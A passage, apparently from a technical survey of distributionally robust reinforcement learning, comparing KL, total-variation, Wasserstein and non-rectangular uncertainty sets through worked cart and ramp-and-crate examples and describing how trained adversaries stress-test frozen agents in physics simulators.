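$$\min_{q:\,D(q\|\hat P)\le\delta}\mathbb E_q[v]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side needs only the nominal model, and every λ gives a valid lower bound. For a radius of 0.072, λ = 10 gives the exact answer of 6.64, and a poor choice such as λ = 20 still gives a valid bound of 6.26. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for robots with continuous actions and trains a generative model to supply samples of the next state. Sampling weakens the guarantee because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, which makes the estimated worst case too high. The error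 is largest when the sample misses a rare, bad outcome.

Increasing δ in a KL set also stops strengthening the adversary beyond a certain point. Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model, the adversary can always send the agent to the worst possible next state. For the cart, this happens at δ = log 10 = 2.30. If the rarest outcome has probability one in a thousand, it happens in every state by δ = 6.9. Beyond that point, the worst case depends only on which nominal probabilities are positive.

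### States with nominal probability zero

Suppose the cart's surroundings also include a canal worth −50. The cart has never ended up in the canal, and the nominal probability of that outcome is zero. Under total variation with the same radius of 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the mark to the canal, and the worst-case mean drops from 7.0 to 2.0. Under KL, the worst-case mean is still 6.64, because any positive probability for the canal would make the divergence infinite. The adversary therefore can't put the cart in the canal at any finite KL radius.

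*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), reviewing earlier work by Bayraksan and Love, calls it *popping* when an outcome goes from zero to positive probability and *suppressing* when the reverse happens. Total variation sets permit both, while KL sets permit only suppressing. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the Burg entropy set, which permits popping. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) points out that the amount of probability the adversary can shift to a new outcome with this set depends on the radius but not on how extreme the outcome is. At a radius of 0.072, the canal could receive 7%, enough to pull the cart's mean below 4.

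Some authors choose KL because it excludes new events. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026) recommends allowing popping when expert opinion or surveys suggest plausible scenarios missing from the data, and forbidding it when nothing supports such scenarios. It uses KL for its own problem. This advice is reasonable for planning around a well-recorded market, but it seems less suitable for testing an agent, because the tester often wants to know about events that nobody has recorded.

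Estimating the nominal model from limited data makes the exclusion worse. Suppose the cart rolls into the canal 1% of the time, and the tester estimates the nominal model from 50 recorded stops. With probability 0.99⁵⁰, about 60%, none of the 50 ends in the canal. The estimate is then zero, and every KL set around it leaves out the true model. It would take about 300 stops to reduce this risk to 5%. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) argues more generally that KL sets can exclude the true distribution while including pathological ones, and can fail to be confidence sets. Gao and Kleywegt cite a result that such sets are confidence regions, but that result applies to a fixed list of outcomes, each of which has been observed. Wang, Bastian and colleagues find a related problem in learning. For radii above the ceiling, the number of samples needed grows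 in proportion to 1/p, which is roughly the number needed to see every possible outcome at least once.

Giving every state a tiny nominal probability would be an obvious fix, but the worst case would then depend on an arbitrary number. If the canal's nominal probability were one in a thousand, an adversary that used the whole radius of 0.072 on it could raise it to about 3%. If it were one in a million, the adversary could still raise it to 0.9%. With a KL set, a thousandfold difference in the nominal probability therefore changes the worst case only about threefold, while a nominal probability of zero stays at zero.

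The opposite repair is to forbid popping in a total variation set, which brings the cart's worst case back to 7.0. Li, Wang and Si build this condition into the definition of their divergence sets, so an outcome with nominal probability zero also has probability zero under every model in the set. This excludes impossible jumps, but also every event that could happen but was not recorded.

### Charging for distance

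None of these sets depends on how far apart two states are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the consequences with the brightness histograms of three photographs. The nominal histogram comes from a camera that loses some contrast. The true image has a KL divergence of 5.05 from it, while a version too dark to make out has a divergence of only 2.33. Any KL set large enough to include the true image must therefore also include the dark one. This happens because KL divergence compares the number of pixels at each grey level separately, so it does not depend on how far apart the levels are.

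The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest total cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving probability costs its amount times the distance it travels. By this measure the true photograph is 30.7 from the nominal one and the dark version 84.0. For a Wasserstein set of radius ε, Gao and Kleywegt's duality theorem gives, in the notation used here,

$$\min_{q:\,W(q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_q[v]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\Big[\min_{x}\big(v(x)+\lambda d(s',x)\big)\Big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

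Here λ is a penalty per unit of distance, and the adversary moves each possible next state to the point where value plus penalty is lowest. In the cart example, let the three stopping points be at 0, 1 and 2 metres and the canal at 20. Moving probability from the mark to the two-metre point lowers the value by 10 over 2 metres, or 5 per metre. Moving it to the canal lowers the value by 60 over 20 metres, or 3 per metre. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary therefore does the most damage by moving 0.1 of probability from the mark to the two-metre point, which lowers the mean to 7.0.

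| Set and radius | Worst mean without the canal | Worst mean with the canal |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.1 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| L2 norm, 0.141 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| KL, 0.072 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Wasserstein, 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Because the radii have different units, the change in each row when the canal appears matters more than the gaps between rows. The total variation set lets the cart jump 20 metres sideways into the water, which no cart could do. The KL set rules out the canal even if a new ramp now leads there. The Wasserstein set seems a sensible compromise only because the canal is far away. If the canal were 3 metres away, just past the last stopping point, the same budget would lower the mean to 0.25, well below the total variation figure.

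The worst case in a Wasserstein uncertainty set depends heavily on how distance between states is defined. This is an advantage when distance tracks what could physically happen, but a problem when the state includes things like battery charge or whether a door is open. Someone then has to decide how much distance a change in each of these counts for.

The budget also limits only the average distance that probability moves, so the adversary can still make long jumps with small probability. If falling into the canal at 20 metres were worth −1,000, the adversary would move about 1.1% of the probability there from the two-metre point, 18 metres away, and bring the mean to −3.1. To rule out long jumps, a tester needs to limit the length of each one. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) do this in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by keeping every altered next state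 within a fixed distance of the predicted one.

The Wasserstein worst case in the table is not unique. The adversary could also move 0.2 of the probability from the mark to the one-metre point, or 0.2 from the one-metre point to the two-metre point. Both alternatives give the same mean of 7.0 at the same Wasserstein distance from the nominal model. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) identifies such ties, and the abrupt switches that come with them, as the main obstacle to differentiating the worst case with respect to the policy. In the cart example, all the moves are between neighbouring stopping points when the canal value is −89, and all go to the canal when it is −91. The mean hardly changes. Two testers with slightly different value estimates could therefore report the same score but publish quite different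 environments.

### Choosing the radius from data

How large does a total variation set around observed frequencies have to be to contain the true probabilities? The distance between the two distributions equals the largest gap, over all groups of next states, between a group's observed frequency and its true probability. For a single group and n independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap of R or more to e^(−2nR²). The cart's four next states form 14 groups, leaving out the empty group and the full one, so

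$$\Pr(\text{true probabilities lie outside radius }R)\le 14\,e^{-2nR^2}.$$

A set of radius 0.1 is therefore a 95% confidence set after 282 recorded stops. With 100 possible next states, it would take about 3,600 stops. The possible next states must all be listed for this calculation, but they need not all have been observed, so it still holds if the canal is on the list and no cart has fallen in.

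The uncertainty set has to be correct for all of an environment's states and actions at once. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard approach of dividing the allowed failure probability equally among the state-action pairs. With 1,000 pairs like the cart's, each pair needs 628 observations instead of 282.

The worst-case return is then a lower bound with at least the set's coverage probability. For the true model P° and any policy π,

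$$\Pr\Big(R(\pi,P^\circ)\ge\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\Big)\ \ge\ \Pr(P^\circ\in\mathcal P).$$

Grand-Clément sets a version of this as an exercise for the policy that robust training produces. That policy depends on the same data as the set, which would invalidate many statistical arguments. This argument still holds because coverage is a property of the set alone, so the guarantee applies to every policy simultaneously. A tester can look at the data, train ten agents on them, pick one, and still quote its worst-case return with the stated confidence.

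A single agent chosen in advance doesn't need that much protection. Suppose the tester knows the four values in the cart example beforehand and wants a 95% lower bound only on the mean value after braking. After 282 stops with an average of 8.0, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the values gives a bound of 3.6, while the total variation set gives 2.0. The second bound is lower because the set covers errors in every direction, including errors that have no effect on this agent.

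*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) starts from the usual goal of maximising the return that a policy will achieve with a chosen probability. This problem is NP-hard, so robust Markov decision processes serve as an approximation. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that the approximation can be suboptimal even with carefully optimised Bayesian credible regions, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence sets. Li, Kuhn and Sutter use classical statistical bounds to argue for ellipsoidal sets around the maximum-likelihood model, but these sets are harder to search because they aren't rectangular.

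Confidence sets also shrink as data accumulate, which is a problem when testing for dynamics shifts. After 28,200 stops the cart's radius is 0.01, and with unlimited data the worst case is the nominal model. Shrinking is correct for estimation error, but a dynamics shift doesn't get smaller as the training data grow. If the amount of training data sets the radius, agents trained on more data get milder tests.

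### When the radius is a tuning parameter

Most robust learning methods for large problems don't derive their radius from a confidence level. Cui, Zhou and colleagues take δ as a given constant, and Wang, Gadot and colleagues treat the temperature as a setting that controls how robust the agent becomes. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis tried several radii for a simulated hopping robot with an altered torso mass. Robustness improved as the radius grew, was stable from 0.045 to 0.075, and deteriorated at 0.12. This is a good way to tune a training method, but the useful range was found using torso-mass changes, so it's weak evidence about what radius would suit any other shift.

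A worst-case score at a tuned radius has no probability attached to it and can depend heavily on the radius chosen. With the canal present, the cart's worst mean under total variation is 8 − 60R for radii up to 0.7, so a radius of 0.05 gives 5.0 and a radius of 0.15 gives −1.0. A tester with no reason to prefer one radius should report the whole curve, or the radius at which the agent first falls below an acceptable score. For the cart and a required mean of zero, that radius is about 0.13. It still depends on the choice of distance, but the tester doesn't have to assume how large the shift will be.

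The curve has known endpoints. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein set of radius zero contains only the observed distribution. Once the radius reaches the greatest distance between any two outcomes, the set contains every distribution over them. For the cart, that distance is 20, and at that radius the adversary can put the cart in the canal every time. An agent's score near that radius therefore depends much more on the canal than on the agent.

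*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) takes a middle course between deriving the radius from a confidence set and guessing it, by fitting the radius to a high quantile of past forecast errors. At the 95% quantile, its loss penalises a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. Further terms keep the radius from growing without limit. The method then adjusts the radius to improve the final decisions, which may make it match the quantile less closely.

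The idea would carry over to testing. A tester could run the nominal model against records from several real floors, measure its prediction error on each, and choose a radius large enough to cover the error on 95% of them. That radius would describe variation between floors, which is much closer to what a tester needs than uncertainty about a single floor. It would still not account for a kind of floor missing from the records.

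### Sets defined by physical parameters

A tester can vary a factor that determines the probabilities, rather than limit their distance from a nominal table. Suppose the cart stops with probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) on a dry patch and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) on a wet one, and a quarter of the patches are wet. The weighted average of the two distributions is the nominal (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If up to half the patches could be wet, the worst case is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), with a mean of 7.25.

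This shift lies inside all the distance-based sets in the table. It moves 0.1 of probability, with a KL divergence of 0.024 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.15. The bounds from those sets range from 1.2 to 7.0. If only wet patches can change, each of these bounds is more pessimistic than necessary. If a new ramp to the canal is also possible, the physical set doesn't cover it, because water on the floor can't send a cart into the canal in this model.

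Physical sets also exclude impossible transitions, which is awkward to do with a limit on distance. In the inventory example of Li, Wang and Si, the next stock level is the current stock plus the order minus customer demand. An adversary who can change only the distribution of demand can't create stock from nothing, however large the radius. Likewise, when a robot's mass or friction varies, every model in the set still obeys the simulator's physics. However, the search for the worst case becomes more complicated. The transitions usually aren't linear in the parameter, so the worst friction may lie in the middle of the range, and a parameter shared across states makes the set non-rectangular.

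The two approaches differ more sharply in simulators, since many of them are deterministic. Suppose the cart always stops 1.00 metre past the mark, and a slightly heavier cart always stops at 1.02 metres. The two next-state distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite. A total variation set of radius 0.1 would allow a 10% chance of landing in the canal but exclude the heavier cart. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is only 0.02, which reflects the small difference in stopping position.

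Adding random noise to the simulator makes KL usable, but the measured size of a shift then depends on the noise. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, moving the average stopping point by a distance d produces a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²). The same increase in the cart's mass produces a divergence of 0.02 when σ is 10 centimetres, which is inside a radius of 0.072, and 2.0 when σ is 1 centimetre, which is far outside it.

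Wang, Gadot and colleagues train under an approximate KL worst case with noisy dynamics, then test on changed noise and physical parameters that they say don't fit their KL assumptions. They report a smaller loss of performance than with ordinary training. So training against one kind of set can help with shifts outside it, but the KL guarantee doesn't cover those shifts, and evidence of the benefit has to come from the tests.

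Some methods combine a physical model with a distance. In Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning, a 2019 method by Abdullah and coauthors, the adversary chooses the parameters of a dynamics model whose average Wasserstein distance from a reference model must stay within a set radius. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this average as taken over the states and actions the agent visits. Every candidate model therefore comes from the same family of dynamics, and the radius describes how far next states can move on average. But the limit allows large changes in rarely visited states, because those states add little to the average. If the cart brakes near the canal on 1% of its steps, the model there could differ from the reference by up to 100 times the radius if it matched everywhere else.

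## Theory: what is lost when each transition is made worst independently

A change in friction or load alters many rows of the transition table at once. If a robot's wheels lose grip on one tile of a polished floor, they will probably lose it on the next tile too, and a heavier load lengthens the stopping distance everywhere. Rectangular sets leave out these links between rows. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) names shared parameters as one natural source of them. Statistical estimation is another, because a confidence region around a maximum-likelihood estimate of the whole table limits the errors in its rows jointly.

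### A ramp and a crate

Suppose a robot has to drive up a ramp and then push a crate across the floor at the top. The ramp and the floor have the same coating. Good grip helps the robot climb, but it also makes the crate harder to slide. The robot climbs the ramp with probability p and moves the crate with probability 1 − p, where p depends on the coating and lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Failure at either stage ends the task, so the chance of success is

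$$p(1-p).$$

The robot's chance is 25% at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% at either end of the range, which is the lowest chance any coating gives it.

The set is not rectangular, because p appears in the transitions out of two different states. A rectangular adversary ignores the link and chooses a separate value for each stage:

$$\min_{p_1,\,p_2\in[0.3,\,0.7]}p_1(1-p_2)=0.3\times0.3=0.09.$$

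The resulting model has a slippery ramp and a sticky floor, and the robot succeeds 9% of the time. The relative gap between the worst coating and the rectangular adversary widens quickly in longer tasks. With five ramps and five crates, the robot's chance of success is about 1 in 2,400 under the worst coating and about 1 in 169,000 under the rectangular adversary.

The gap exists only because grip helps at one stage and hurts at the other. If the second stage were another ramp, the chance of success would be p², and its minimum would be 9% whether or not the two stages shared the same grip. A shared parameter therefore creates a gap only when its worst value depends on where the agent is.

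### Dynamics that change between the stages

The 9% is possible if p changes between the two steps. For example, the robot might climb the ramp in the early morning, when frost has lowered p to 0.3, and reach the crate after the sun has dried the floor and raised p to 0.7. It then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Both values of p lie within the allowed range, but no single value gives this result.

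Grand-Clément proves a general version. The *s-rectangular extension* of a set 𝒫 is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. To build it, one collects all the transitions that 𝒫 allows out of each state and then combines them freely:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal P)=\prod_{s}\{P(s,\cdot,\cdot):P\in\mathcal P\}.$$

Now let the adversary pick a new member of 𝒫 at every step, after seeing the current state but before the agent acts. Write κ for the adversary's rule for doing so. If 𝒫 is compact and the policy π depends only on the current state, then

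$$\inf_{\kappa}R(\pi,\kappa)=\min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal P)}R(\pi,P).$$

If the adversary also sees the action first, the same result holds with the sa-rectangular extension. Only the rows for the current state affect the next transition, so links between rows do not restrict an adversary who can choose again at each step. The right-hand side contains a single fixed model, so a tester can build one environment with a permanently slippery ramp and a permanently sticky floor, and the agent's return there equals its worst return under changing grip.

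The rectangular test is therefore right when the dynamics can change between visits to different states and the changes can line up with the agent's progress. Variation alone is not enough. If p were 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, chosen at random before each stage, the robot would succeed 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, more often than on the worst fixed coating. Changes line up with the stages when the robot always climbs in the morning frost, when its own work causes the change (such as motors heating up on the ramp), or when an opponent controls the conditions. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the wider point that a set over transition rows, a probability distribution over models and one unknown model fixed from the start need not define the same control problem.

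Grand-Clément also considers an adversary who has to choose the whole table before seeing the current state. In his example, slightly recast, the state is the last toss of a coin, and the agent earns 1 whenever the next toss repeats it. The agent has no decisions to make. The adversary can set the coin's bias anywhere from certain heads to certain tails. At a discount factor of 0.9, no fixed bias can push the return below 4.99, out of a possible 10. An adversary who changes the bias before every toss can make the coin alternate between heads and tails, so the agent earns nothing. This adversary doesn't need to see the state, because it has complete control over every toss. With less control, it would have to guess the agent's state, and the worst-case return would lie between the fixed-model and rectangular values.

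### A parameter that is fixed but unknown

If the coating doesn't change during the task, 9% is still a valid lower bound, but it is loose, and we can't tell how loose from the rectangular calculation.

The error matters more when comparing agents. Suppose a second robot avoids the ramp and the crate by taking an unreliable lift, and succeeds 15% of the time whatever the coating. The first robot is better by at least six percentage points on every possible floor, but the rectangular test scores it at 9%, below the second robot's 15%. Robust training over the rectangular set would wrongly choose the lift for the same reason. A pessimistic score is safe to use as a guarantee, but using it to choose between agents can select one that is worse in every possible environment.

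The 9% model does not show that the tester has discovered a failure, because its rows imply different values of the parameter p. The ramp implies p = 0.3 and the floor implies p = 0.7, so the failure can occur only if grip changes by 0.4 between the two stages. A tester can check for this problem by working out the parameter value that each row of the worst-case model implies.

An agent with memory can also learn a fixed parameter and adjust to it, and another of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much this can help. The state is again the last toss of a coin with unknown bias, and the agent bets on whether the next toss will repeat it. A bet on a repeat earns 0 if correct and −1 if wrong, while a bet on a change earns 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of −3.33. A policy that watches one toss and from then on bets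 as if the coin were biased toward that side guarantees −2.66, provided the bias is fixed. If the adversary can choose a new bias after seeing each toss, no policy with memory can guarantee more than the best policy without memory.

### Budgets for deviations

Researchers have tried several ways of restoring the links between transitions, and the effects on the ramp and the crate vary considerably from one method to another. In the table, the nominal value of p is 0.5.

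| What the adversary may do | Lowest chance of success |
|---|---|
| Choose one p for both stages | 21% |
| Change p by at most 0.1 between the stages | 18% |
| Move one stage away from its nominal value | 15% |
| Change both stages within one overall limit that admits every real coating | 9% |
| Choose p separately at each stage | 9% |

The 15% comes from a budget of one deviation. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, start from a rectangular set but let at most D states depart from their nominal transitions. Their justification is probabilistic. If each state s deviates independently with probability αₛ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviating states is no more than

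$$\sum_s\alpha_s+\tfrac13\log\tfrac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\sum_s\alpha_s}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

With 100 states that each deviate 5% of the time, this comes to 13.5 at 99% confidence, so a budget of 13 is enough. With that budget, the adversary can't make all 100 states worst-case at once.

This argument assumes that states deviate independently. If one cause, such as a wet floor, changes all 100 states together 5% of the time, each state still deviates with probability 0.05, but the budget of 13 fails in 5% of cases instead of 1%, each time by 87 states. The same problem occurs on a small scale in the ramp and crate example. Every coating other than the nominal one changes both stages, so a budget of one excludes every real shift. That budget gives a minimum of 15%, which is below the true minimum of 21%, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

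Mannor and his coauthors study two versions of the budget. In one, the adversary fixes the deviating states in advance, and finding the best robust policy is NP-hard. In the other, the adversary chooses when to deviate as the agent moves. For example, with one deviation left, it can wait to see which of two states the agent reaches and use the deviation there. This version counts deviating steps rather than deviating states, and backward induction solves it if the state includes the remaining budget.

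That solution assumes the agent learns of each deviation after it happens. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter route, where a storm is visible. Grand-Clément objects that an agent that observes only states usually can't tell an unlucky outcome from a changed probability. This matters much less for testing, because when the policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, only the adversary has to count the deviations. The worst case is then an ordinary decision problem with D + 1 copies of each state.

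A generalisation called *k-rectangularity* replaces the count with a label for what the adversary can still do. It requires that the adversary's past choices leave at most k different sets of future possibilities. A budget of D deviations needs k = D + 1. But a continuous shared parameter leaves a different possibility for each of its values, so the coating doesn't satisfy the condition for any finite k.

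### One limit for the whole table

A milder version of the same idea limits the deviation summed over the table and lets the adversary choose how to distribute it. The Lp sets of Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, for which the worst model can be approximated efficiently, have this form. Each is a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for every way of dividing the total radius among the state-action pairs. When the radius is small and p = 2, the adversary divides it roughly in proportion to how often the agent visits each pair.

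Kumar, Gupta and colleagues argue for these sets by comparing a sphere with the cube around it. Most of a high-dimensional cube lies near its corners, outside the sphere, and the corners represent models in which everything deviates at once. In ten dimensions the sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube. This comparison overstates the practical difference, because the adversary picks a single point, regardless of the volume around it. For small changes, the return falls roughly in proportion to each deviation. If n rows matter equally, separate limits allow n times the loss that one row could cause, while a shared L2 limit of the same size allows √n times that loss. With 100 rows, separate limits therefore allow ten times as much loss as the shared limit, a serious gap, but one that grows with √n, far more slowly than exponentially.

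A limit on the total change does not rule out the rectangular adversary's model of the ramp and the crate, which gives the 9%. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance of climbing drops by 0.2 and the chance of moving the crate rises by 0.2. Any Lp limit that allows these changes also allows both chances to drop by 0.2, as they do in the rectangular adversary's model, because the limit depends on the size of each change and not on its direction.

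Budgets and total limits both treat many large deviations at once as improbable, which is sensible for independent estimation errors. But a shift in friction or load is expected to cause large deviations everywhere, and the useful information is how their directions are related. It also remains unproved whether training over an Lp set reaches the best policy, because Kumar, Gupta and colleagues rely on a convergence guarantee for policy-gradient methods of the kind that Kitamura and colleagues refuted for general sets.

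### Sets built from shared factors

*Factor-based* sets, also called r-rectangular, look more promising, because the same unknown quantity really does appear in many rows. They are the mixture sets described earlier:

$$P(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i .$$

Here u is the known weights and wⁱ are the factors, which the adversary chooses. For instance, a repair van's next job might come from household or business customers, in proportions that depend on where the van is now. These proportions are the known weights, and the unknown factors are the distributions of jobs within the two groups. If business customers start reporting harder faults, every row that draws on them gets worse.

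Grand-Clément shows that this link makes no difference to the worst-case return of a policy that depends only on the current state, as long as rewards do not depend on the next state:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal P)}R(\pi,P).$$

This is because the adversary wants each factor to put its probability on next states with low value. Those values are the same in every row, so the same version of a factor is worst for every row. An adversary who could choose each row separately would make the same choices. The ramp and the crate can't be written in this form, since their worst case changes when the link is removed. Factor-based sets may still be smaller, because r factors take less data to estimate than a whole table, but sharing the factors doesn't itself make the test less pessimistic.

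The condition on rewards is necessary. In the example where the agent earns 1 for a repeated toss, the coin is a single factor shared by both states, and the reward depends on the next state. The agent gets 4.99 under the worst fixed bias but zero under the rectangular extension. The link between the states matters a great deal here, but finding the worst case is NP-hard in general, even with one factor. Early papers on these sets claimed that the worst case could be computed efficiently, but they did not always state the condition prominently. Grand-Clément concludes that it may be easier to use rectangular sets directly.

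### Limits on how fast the dynamics change

A speed limit addresses the problem with the ramp and the crate more directly than a budget does. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the dynamics by a vector of physical parameters ψ and let it move only a distance L at each step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L .$$

In their pendulum example, a rectangular adversary can make the mass and rod length very different from one step to the next, whereas wear would change them gradually. For the ramp and the crate, the lowest chance of success is 0.3(0.7 − L) for L up to 0.4. It falls from 21% for a fixed coating (L = 0) to 9% for one that can cross its whole range between the stages (L = 0.4).

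To compute the worst case, one adds the current parameters to the state and lets the adversary choose the next change. For a fixed policy, finding that worst case is again an ordinary decision problem, whether or not the agent can observe the parameters. But three parameters with ten possible values each multiply the number of states by 1,000.

Training is harder. An agent that observes the parameters can learn by a version of value iteration that converges. If the agent doesn't observe them, there may be no best policy that depends only on the state, and the remaining guarantee is a weak bound on how quickly the worst-case objective can drift. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and transition rows that change by 0.001 per step, the bound allows the objective to move by 9.9 per step. The largest possible return is 100, so after eleven steps the bound no longer restricts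 the objective.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues tested the idea on five bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. They set L to 0.001, so a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. To test each trained agent, they trained a new adversary against it with the same speed limit. They scaled the scores so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3, an existing robust method, gets 1. Adding the speed limit to M2TD3 raised the average score to 2.9, even though the agent couldn't observe the parameters. Preparing for impossibly fast changes evidently lowers performance a lot when the real changes are slow.

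The advantage disappeared in the worst fixed environment. When Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues tested every agent on a grid of 1,000 constant parameter settings, the lowest scores were 1.02 with the speed limit and 1.0 without it, and both varied widely between training runs. On the simulated ant, the agent trained with the limit scored −0.06, no better than ordinary training. A version that could observe the parameters scored only 0.39 across the five bodies, even though it had scored highest against the slow adversary.

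The scores against the slow adversary are also suspiciously close to the average scores over the grid. The two overall scores differ by at most 0.22 for each of the ten methods whose scores aren't fixed by the scaling. The most likely explanation is that an adversary limited to 0.001 per step had little chance to reach bad settings, so the test mostly measured performance in typical ones. If so, the parameters' starting point matters as much as how fast they move. A tester who uses a speed limit should also search for the worst starting point.

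### Sets limited to named variables

Domain knowledge can narrow a set in another way, by specifying which variables may change. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, split each state into a part s¹ whose dynamics may shift and a part s² whose dynamics stay as they were in training. The adversary picks a new distribution ν for the first part only:

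$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\nu(s'^1\mid s,a)\,P_0(s'^2\mid s,a,s'^1),\qquad D(\nu\,\|\,P_0)\le\delta .$$

Here P₀ is the training model, and the divergence applies only to the first part. The method needs a causal graph showing which variables influence which, and it assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several of them.

One experiment used a 6 × 6 grid beside a cliff, with an agent that moved at random. The state also included a noise variable that the agent's actions didn't affect. The estimated value was −1,136 under the training dynamics. At the stricter of two settings, it fell to −1,448 when the adversary could change everything and to −1,416 when the adversary could change only the agent's movement. Interference with the noise variable accounted for about a tenth of the larger drop.

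The difference was larger in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 1,440 states, where discharge from intensive care earns 1 and death earns −1. The treatment policy had a value of −0.037 in training. Even at the milder setting, an adversary with access to all the dynamics lowered this to −0.939, which is close to certain death and so nearly useless for judging a policy. An adversary who could change only how blood glucose fluctuates lowered it to −0.662, with a standard error of 0.148. Singh and colleagues present the restricted adversary as a more faithful model of a hospital with a different share of diabetic patients. That seems plausible, but they don't report the policy's value in such a hospital, and a milder estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

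These sets are still sa-rectangular, so naming variables rules out changes of the wrong kind but doesn't make the remaining changes consistent with each other. If grip were the named variable for the ramp and the crate, the adversary could still choose low grip on the ramp and high grip on the floor, and the answer would still be 9%.

### The case for rectangular sets

Researchers still use rectangular sets despite these objections, largely because they are tractable. Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees the Bellman equation used by the standard algorithms. Most of the alternatives either bring back a hard optimisation problem or enlarge the state space. Factor-based sets are easy to handle mainly when they give the same answer as rectangular sets.

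Rectangular sets also err on the safe side. Assuming a link between transitions that doesn't exist is far more dangerous. For example, years of traffic may have worn away the coating on the ramp while the floor kept its grip. The robot's chance of success is then 9%, even though nothing changes during the task, but a tester who assumed a single p for both surfaces would have guaranteed at least 21%.

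When only a few parameters matter, a tester can run both searches. The grid of Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues took 5,000 episodes per agent for three parameters, but the same resolution would take 5 million for six. The ramp robot would pass under either assumption if the required success rate were 5%, and fail under both if it were 30%. At 15%, the verdict depends on whether the ramp and the floor can differ in grip when the robot uses them, which a tester can measure.

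## Simulator experiments: adversaries that perturb the dynamics

A physics simulator computes the next state from the current state and action. It has no table of transition probabilities to search row by row, so the tester trains an *adversary*, a second program that alters the simulated dynamics and gains whatever reward the agent loses. The adversary faces the same decision problem as in the theory but solves it by trial and error. The model it finds may be much less harmful than the worst one, and the tester can't tell from the final score how large the gap is.

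### Turning a simulator into a worst-case test

1. Freeze the agent. It stops learning, so any change in its score comes from the dynamics or from chance.
2. Define the allowed changes. The tester decides what the adversary controls (friction, say, or a push on one foot), how far it can go, and whether it acts once per episode or at every step. These decisions define the uncertainty set.
3. Optimise the adversary against the frozen agent. A grid search is enough for two or three parameters that stay constant during an episode. An adversary that acts at every step usually needs reinforcement learning.
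4. Repeat the search from several random seeds and with several learning settings. Keep the adversary that lowers the agent's score most.
5. Freeze that adversary too, and measure the agent's average score on fresh episodes.

If the frozen adversary responds only to the current state, the adversary and the simulator together form a fixed transition model that other testers can rerun.

Random perturbations are a poor substitute for a trained adversary. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), an agent learned to land a simulated spacecraft under random perturbations and handled them well. An adversary trained against the frozen agent still made its landings less precise, using perturbations within the same bounds.

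The seeds in the fourth step are the adversary's, and the tester takes the minimum over them because each is another attempt to find the same agent's worst case. Researchers who compare training methods also train several agents per method and average over those agents. In a paper, "five seeds" may refer only to five agents per method, each tested against a single adversary.

Fresh episodes matter because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to underestimate the agent's true average in that setting. Suppose the true average is 100 in each of 1,000 parameter settings, single episodes have a standard deviation of 10, and the tester runs five episodes in each setting. The lowest of the 1,000 averages will typically be about 85. Rerunning the apparent worst setting corrects this error, but not the opposite error of overestimating the worst-case score because the search missed the worst setting.

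### Choosing among sampled next states

EWoK is the method Wang, Gadot and colleagues use to sample from the KL worst case. At each step, the simulator runs the agent's action N times from the same state. EWoK then keeps one of the resulting next states, with a probability that falls with its value:

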